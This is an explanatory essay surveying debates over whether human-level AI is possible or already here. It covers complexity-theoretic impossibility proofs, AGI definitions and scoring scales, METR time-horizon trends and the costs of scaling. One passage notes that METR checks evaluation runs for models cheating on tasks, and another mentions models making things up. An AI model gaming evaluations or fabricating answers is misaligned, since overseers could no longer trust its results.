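Here n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. Suppose every situation allows 1,000 possible actions, ten of which a person might take. A program that picks at random is then human-like 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program has to be human-like only 1.01% of the time. Her method also doesn't have to work on every attempt, as long as its chance of success is not vanishingly small.

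The old problem in the reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Ciphers give some intuition for why. If the labels are produced by a cipher with a secret key, a short program containing the key predicts them all, but they look random to anyone without the key.

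Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Someone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give her method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method succeeds once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts leave less than a 1% chance that it never does.
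4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

Each step is fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The team concludes that Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. Real engineers have worse data than she does, so their task should be even harder.

The team concludes from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single substantial capacity such as language or reasoning. It calls existing systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously. Building one capacity at a time would not help either, it argues, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole mind.

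### Whose behaviour is in the data?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the first step. When the team describes Dr. Ingenia's task, D is human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can generate, including the bit strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those strings, in which case it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the team's paper does require the method to work "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof can work, but it then shows only that no method can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

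The proof uses nothing specific to people, so it would apply to any other learning task. Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would imply that nobody could train a network to label them, yet a network did this well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which requires little more than averaging the pixels.

Guerzhoy finds a possible defence in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. The defence is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to generate it. He answers that this requirement excludes very little, since fast programs can also generate gibberish and the output of ciphers. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as those.

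A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on one of van Rooij's talks states the theorem more cautiously, saying that learning a model of human cognition is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is closer to what the proof supports, but every practical learning method makes assumptions. Image networks, for example, are designed on the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Two of the paper's authors have since repeated the stronger conclusion.

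Guerzhoy thinks that a repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that no built-in assumptions could make this behaviour learnable. Another option is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, someone who encrypts messages by hand with a secret pad of random letters is unpredictable to anyone without the pad. But predicting those messages is a poor test of intelligence, because other people could not do it either.

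Children also pose a problem for the strong conclusion. A child learns to behave like a person from a modest amount of experience, and if the mind is a computer, as the team grants, her brain uses a learning method that works. Yet she would do no better than anyone else at Perfect-vs-Chance. The team could reply that evolution gave her a very good starting point, and that engineers would have to find an equivalent. That may be extremely difficult, but the theorem does not measure the difficulty.

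### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

Even a correct hardness proof covers only the worst cases of a problem. Suppose a host has to decide which of four people to invite to dinner, under these rules:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Bob comes, Cara must come.
- Ann and Cara cannot both come.
- If Ann comes, Dan must come.
- If Dan comes, Bob must come.

There are 16 possible guest lists, but the host does not have to try them all. If Ann comes, then Dan must come, so Bob must come, so Cara must come, and that breaks the third rule. Ann must therefore stay at home, so Bob and Cara come, and Dan can either come or stay at home. With 100 people there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, but the host never needs to follow more than 200 such chains.

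This works because each rule involves only two people, so ruling out one option settles the other. If a rule can involve three people, as in "Ann, Bob or Cara must come", ruling out Ann still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. The general problem is then NP-hard, but many large cases are still easy. If there are few rules, almost any sensible search finds a list quickly, and engineers who check chip designs routinely solve problems of this type with hundreds of thousands of variables. The NP-hardness of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular dinner is impossible to plan. Guerzhoy makes the same point with the formal version of this problem.

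A similar result for neural networks dates from 1992, when Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are easy to check) to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers nonetheless now train networks with billions of weights. They do not need a perfect fit, and their data are not the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) accepts that the result does not make every practical case hard, but adds that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect training to find them. Researchers have to test whether training succeeds on a given kind of data.

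So human behaviour could still be one of the hard cases, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown otherwise. But Dr. Ingenia's target is so low that existing systems are relevant evidence. Chatbots usually answer an ordinary question with something a person might say, which a random string of letters almost never does. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the likeness between chatbots and people disappears under rigorous testing, and they cite studies in which networks process images or speech differently from people. Those studies show real differences, but not that the networks perform near chance.

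The paper also says that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This may be true but matter little. About 10³⁰ possible situations take 100 bits to describe. A system that failed in one in a billion of them would fail in about 10²¹, but if failures were no more common than that in practice, a user would hardly ever see one.

The team could make a better reply by using Dreyfus's point that success on simple cases means little if difficulty grows exponentially. But how quickly performance falls as situations get more complicated is an empirical question.

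### Behaving like a person and being able to do the work

If the proof were sound, it would limit how closely a machine trained on examples could approximate human behaviour. This would matter a great deal to psychologists who want to use language models as models of the mind or in place of human participants in experiments. Much of the paper is a warning to them, but that warning does not depend on the theorem, since a system can produce the right answers by a process quite unlike ours.

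A limit on how humanlike a program can be does not necessarily limit how useful it can be. A program might find correct proofs by methods no mathematician would use. It would fail Dr. Ingenia's standard but meet an employer's. Reinforcement learning can also train a program without examples of how people do the task. The two standards overlap in jobs such as teaching or negotiating, where success depends on anticipating what people will say and do. To extend the limit to paid work in general, the team would have to show that the work itself is intractable to learn, which the proof does not address.

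The team also argues, more modestly, that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable method that is sure to produce it. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. But optimists usually claim that AGI is likely, and the lack of such a proof doesn't refute that.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reject the assumption that van Rooij's team grants. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. They conclude that an artificial intelligence equal to ours is impossible because it would need such a model, whether engineers train it on data or write it by hand.

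Complex systems are hard to predict. Even the simple rule "next x = 4x(1 − x)" is chaotic. Two starting values that differ by one ten-millionth usually produce completely different values after about 25 steps, so a tiny error in a model can ruin its forecasts. Brains are far harder to predict, because the connections between their parts also change as a person learns.

In his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Simon called the book formidable and its main argument original. The main reply is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) by William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university. Rapaport argues that the book shows only that perfect emulation of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. It does not show that such emulation is logically impossible, or that no other kind of theory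 could work. Bar-Hillel's supposed proof about machine translation had the same weakness.

A model can also be useful without being complete. Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and nobody can forecast what it will be on a particular afternoon six months ahead. But in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather records, forecast weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than a leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested.

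The book's predictions have held up poorly. One chapter argues that machines will not master human language. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the book, and conversation is now one of the things language models do best. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that this counts as mastery, but the models became this fluent without anyone producing the mathematical model of the brain that the book claims is necessary.

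If Landgrebe and Smith are right about complex systems, nobody will ever run a faithful copy of a human mind on a computer. To rule out a machine with equal abilities, they would also have to show that such a machine needs a model of the human brain. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain.

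## The view that there is no single finish line

Optimists and critics mostly treat human-level ability as a single distant goal and argue about whether deep learning can reach it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it already has. Other writers think that no such goal matters, or that nobody can measure how far away it is before knowing how to reach it.

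### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen's team, made up of a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist at UC San Diego, published its argument as an invited comment in *Nature*. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say people can still recognise clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which does not.

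Erika Johnson, writing about the essay for the University of California, lists what the team thinks general intelligence does not require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. No person is perfect or masters every subject, so the team considers it unfair to demand this of a machine. It judges machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence from their behaviour. The least demanding evidence is adequate conversation. In March 2025 another group at the university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human. More demanding evidence includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, which the team thinks the best language models have also achieved. The only evidence still missing is revolutionary scientific discovery,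 which few people ever achieve.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the team's answers to objections. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models do not set their own goals, but we would call an oracle intelligent even if it only answered questions. They have no bodies, but we would credit an alien with intelligence even if we knew it only by radio. They need far more examples than a child does, but someone who took ten years to master chess is no less skilled than someone who reached the same level in one.

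That last answer is the weakest. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if someone invented a new game, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. If intelligence is the ability to learn, as Chollet thinks, a test should measure that difference between them. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous page, also pointed out that the team defines general intelligence by what people can do, then dismisses tasks that need a body as human-centred.

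The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected there that good answers cannot establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored replies could give the same answers. Such a table is physically impossible, since 30 symbols allow about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ messages of 100 characters and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. He also argues, more practically, that we need more evidence from a machine that engineers have worked hard to make sound human than from a person, whose answers we know come from an unaided human brain. Similarly, a shopper who knows that imitation fruit is on sale should look twice at an apple. This is a good reason to test machines on problems their developers could not have prepared for, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results.

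Vannacci (2026) argued in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that the known mechanism by which a model generates text is enough to explain its behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. But if neuroscientists could one day explain everything people say by the firing of neurons, those people would still be intelligent. And although researchers know how they trained the models, they don't know in any detail how the resulting abilities work.

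The team has a respectable case that AGI is here under its own definition, but that definition leaves out speed, efficiency and profitability, treating them as possible products of intelligence rather than parts of it. Someone could therefore accept the claim and still expect the same models to do employees' work unreliably for years.

Some executives define AGI much more loosely. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A single success is a very easy standard to meet when many agents can try. If each agent had a one in 100,000 chance of creating such an app, 100,000 independent agents would have a 63% chance of creating at least one, even though any given agent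 would almost certainly fail.

### A threshold that changes nothing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that it matters who is right about the date. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Their follow-up essay for AI Snake Oil, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that if a company declared it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

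They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it affected the war almost at once. They argue that AGI would have no such visible moment and no immediate effect. After researchers invent a method, companies still have to build useful products with it, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. This took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies.

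For example, suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, two for discovery and eight for trials and approval. An AI system that made discovery instantaneous would shorten the process by only 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the economy is like this, with growth limited by whatever improves least.

They also think every kind of definition fails. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so a laboratory test couldn't show whether a system meets the definition. Nobody can see inside a system well enough to apply a definition based on humanlike understanding. And if the definition is a set of tests, developers can train for the tests without making anything useful.

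They imagine a much improved version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that searches the web and uses software tools. It could beat any person at chess by downloading a chess program, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI. It still could not learn a new skill from experience without further training.

How far a method's effects can spread depends partly on how general it is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe generality as a ladder, where each rung reduces the human effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Programmable computers replaced machines built for one purpose, machine learning replaced much hand-written code, and pretrained language models can take on many tasks from a written request. Nobody knows how many rungs remain. In the 1950s, some researchers thought programmable computers had already brought them close to the top.

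Their argument is about AI's effects on the world, so it leaves open whether AI will reach human-level ability. A model could match people at nearly every cognitive task in 2030 and still take until 2060 to change most workplaces. The argument is weakest where the developer and the customer are the same company. An AI laboratory can adopt its own new model within days, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and better models could then help it build the next ones sooner. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought other bottlenecks would limit this process, known as recursive self-improvement, but admitted they could be wrong.

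The caveat has since become more prominent. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and added that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. He still holds the view, but it depends on the absence of an event that Amodei believes has begun. Ordinary ups and downs in AI progress matter much less to the framework. In a guide for readers of their newsletter, since renamed AI as Normal Technology, he and his co-author found it strange that people had adopted their view after a disappointing release of GPT-5, since one product is very little evidence about the course of AI.

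### Why there may be no scale

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) accepts that there is a goal, a machine that can handle the full range of problems people solve, but argues that nobody can say how far away it is.

Roitblat relies on a distinction that Simon drew in 1973. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a known starting position, a fixed set of moves and a test for success. An ill-structured problem, such as what to do about climate change, lacks some or all of these, and much of the work is deciding how to frame it. Roitblat thinks building general intelligence is an ill-structured problem. A generally intelligent machine would have to invent its own ways of approaching a problem, so its builders cannot list the necessary steps in advance or count how many they have taken.

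One of his examples is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. It has 62 squares and each domino covers two, but 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. Proving this doesn't require trying one arrangement after another. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one square of each.

The puzzle also shows how a progress measure can mislead. Placing 30 of the 31 dominoes is easy and looks like 97% of the job, but the last domino will never fit. Someone who has placed no dominoes but thinks about the squares' colours is much closer to the answer. Roitblat expects something similar in AI, where progress may seem to stall until someone makes a discovery, after which the remaining step could be small. His view therefore allows for AGI arriving soon, even though he firmly believes that present models will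 not get there.

His separate case against present models rests on what he calls "anthropogenic debt". People choose the problem, the training data, the network's design and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts numbers. He compares this to a runner who drives nearly the whole marathon and walks across the line. But people also inherit problems, notation and methods from others, so relying on others' work cannot by itself rule out intelligence. The more useful question is how much of the work others have done, which Roitblat recommends studying. If researchers found that a system needed less and less human framing for new kinds of problem, they would have a rough version of the scale he thinks is missing.

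He also wrote that models could report known insights but would not solve insight problems that had no known answer. OpenAI's results on open problems in mathematics are evidence against this. They are weaker evidence against his wider point, because mathematical conjectures, unlike problems in climate policy, come with a clear statement of what would settle them.

### Ten abilities with ten points each

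The most detailed attempt to build a scale is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 30 researchers, including the critic Gary Marcus. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

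| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks are often simple for people. To test memory storage, a tester might ask a model to summarise the end of a story it read the day before. Retrieval includes not making things up, so a model asked about Napoleon's South African campaign should answer that there wasn't one. GPT-5 has several successors as of late 2026, and they would probably score higher.

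*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework with fixing its ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop an area after seeing a system score poorly on it. It also notes that the framework uses breadth to mean coverage of those areas, not the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and his coauthors do not claim that the score predicts automation, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every number in the table.

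However, Roitblat's objection to human intelligence tests applies here. A short test is informative about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also reason well. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A machine's score on one task is therefore a much poorer guide to its performance on tasks the test left out.

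### The average and the weakest ability

The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Without memory storage it would score 63%. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, under equal weights, a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory still earns nine points towards AGI for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent.

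The choice of average matters most in extrapolation. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. If the total kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the weakest ability scored zero in both models, so extrapolating from it gives no date. Both calculations use the same table, and with only two models, neither is a very reliable forecast.

Two later systems could each total 90, one by scoring nine out of ten on every ability and the other by earning full marks on nine abilities while still being unable to store a memory. Judged by the average, they are equally close to human-level general ability, but judged by the weakest ability, the first is at 90% and the second is at zero. The second system might be superb at any task that fits into a single session, but it would start each session with no memory of earlier ones. The weakest ability determines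 whether a system can do a job that needs every ability, while the average is more informative if the work can be divided so that people or software supply what is missing.

A plain average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores, each as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the result to zero. This is too harsh for some purposes, since a system that lacks one ability gets the same result as a system that lacks all ten. The system with nine out of ten on everything would still get 90%.

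Amnesia illustrates the disagreement with Chen's team. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, likened language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great trouble forming new memories. He said that such deficits do not mean a person lacks general intelligence, and most people would agree. Yet a patient who could store nothing new would score at most 90 on the Hendrycks scale and would struggle in most jobs. Chen's team can therefore call a system generally intelligent despite conspicuous gaps, while the scale requires the full set of abilities.

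According to R&D World, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. The percentage means little without a scale. He also predicted that within a couple of years AI would still be uneven, but even its weakest abilities would be good enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer. This prediction is much easier to check, because it would be wrong if the best systems in 2028 still failed at many ordinary computer tasks, even if their average performance were high.

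## Whether the curves keep rising, and at what cost

People who disagree about what counts as human-level ability can still ask whether AI systems are improving as fast as before, and what each improvement costs. Most answers start from METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of tasks a model completes half the time against the model's release date.

### How METR builds its chart

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks behind the original chart ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

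For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to work as fast as they can from the same instructions the models get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. It then runs each model six times on each task (about eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*), checks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits the success curve described earlier.

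The horizon averages over very uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human timings are the weakest part of the method. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the timings matter. METR leaves out people who failed a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

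But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's timings made every task look half as long as it is, they would halve every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for example because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. For now, the chart is much better evidence for the growth rate of horizons than for their length.

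### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The first four figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

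From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is a doubling every 4.7 months. Other start dates give other answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives four months. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The differences matter a great deal to anyone who extrapolates:

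| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from 12 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 27 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 15 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

The fastest estimate uses the fewest models and depends most on the latest ones, which METR measures least reliably. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The remaining uncertainty is much larger. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

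The noise comes from a shortage of long tasks. To find the length at which a model starts to fail half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on which it mostly fails. But METR (2026) notes in a progress report that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the suite. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is little more than a lower bound. New tasks are expensive because people have to be timed on them, and timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take a working week would take 6,000 hours of expert labour.

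Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on METR's newer suite, but it says the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If the estimates become less accurate as tasks get longer, the error could change the doubling time.

The trend also appears outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though often with weaker data. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

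### A second measure of the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability level, that each benchmark has a difficulty level, and that a score depends on the gap between the two. It then finds the levels that best fit all the known scores. When models score near the maximum on one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale, provided that some models have been tested on both. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

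In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, so the best public models have kept improving at close to that rate.

This agrees well with the time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both measures depend largely on tasks that software can mark, so both could fail to measure the same abilities.

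The same progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's chart, which measures task length in hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, cites Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the METR chart with the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The comparison fits the chart's influence but not its vertical axis. An extra part per million of carbon dioxide is the same amount of gas at any level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale, so a higher score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If he is right, "exponential" describes growth in task length, and there may be no fact about whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

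A change in the rate of progress on a single measure is still informative, and METR thinks it has found one. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for more possible sources of error.

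Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts the finding but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast.

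The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's could both be right if the extra money went into staff, data and experiments.

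### A ceiling that would not show in the data

A logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, starts out looking exponential and later levels off at a maximum. The difference between the two is easy to calculate. If both start out together, then at any later moment

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − (logistic ÷ its maximum)

So at 1% of its maximum the logistic curve is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its maximum it is only 10% below. Suppose that no system built by current methods will ever have a horizon longer than 120 hours, or three working weeks, and that the horizon has reached 12 hours after doubling every four months. The two curves then continue as follows:

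| Months from now | Horizon with a ceiling of 120 hours | Horizon without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 13 hours |
| 6 | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| 13 | 60 hours | 120 hours |
| 25 | 108 hours | 1,080 hours |

METR's interval for a single model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it could not tell 12 hours from 13. Even after a year, the curves differ only by a factor of two. A ceiling could be two years away without showing in today's data.

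Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 frontier models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the logistic curve because the paper measures errors in the horizons themselves, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate the total. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as one from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

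Later models don't fit this curve. A logistic curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, and METR's estimates for the best models of mid-2025 were around two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR's larger suite gave somewhat longer horizons, which might raise the ceiling to six. Eleven days after the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and in May it added Claude Mythos Preview.

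Ge and colleagues also offer a more interesting model, in which the horizon is a product of two S-curves:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from pre-training, and reasoning ability from training a model to work through long chains of thought. When several S-curves multiply, each new one can keep the total climbing steeply while the older ones flatten, and growth stops only when the last has levelled off. One fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The fit is meant to show that the same data are compatible with very different futures, and that continued exponential growth would depend on further breakthroughs. It is not intended as a forecast.

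The idea matches the history described earlier, when developers found reinforcement learning after pre-training had stalled. But OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, more than a year after base ability began to slow on the fitted curve. Adding a third S-curve would let the model fit this change, and more curves could fit later ones. The model explains well why past growth was smooth, but it cannot predict a plateau unless forecasters know that no new curve is coming.

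METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. The second reason is correct, but it is an equally good reason not to be confident that there is no ceiling. Any useful estimate of a ceiling has to come from knowledge of what drives the trend.

### What each step costs

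In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that OpenAI's 2020 scaling law shows very poor returns, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. People usually plot the law on two logarithmic axes, where it is a straight line heading down, and Ord argues that this makes the poor returns look like steady progress. If a training run costs $100 million, one with a million times the compute would cost $100 trillion at the same prices, close to a year of the world's economic output.

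Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers have already managed one such halving, that a second would take another million times as much compute, and that a third would probably be out of reach.

The 2020 law's estimate that halving loss takes a million times the compute is less reliable than it seems, because the law ignores the floor below which loss cannot fall. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's later formula, Chinchilla's loss is already less than twice that floor, so no amount of compute could halve it. But halving the gap between its loss and the floor would take only about 50 times the compute, or about two and a half years if compute grows fivefold each year.

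Ord is also sceptical of the methods that took over from pre-training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he interprets OpenAI's published charts for o1 as showing that using about 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning improves performance as much as using 100 times the compute when the model answers. Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it was a tiny part of training costs. A tenfold increase adds 9% to the total when reinforcement learning makes up 1% of training costs, but multiplies the total by 5.5 when it makes up half.

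Letting a model work longer on each answer has a similar problem. Ord's example is a preview of OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 scored about 88% on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle. He thinks a person on an online job site would solve one for less than $5. Charts of such results often use a logarithmic cost axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

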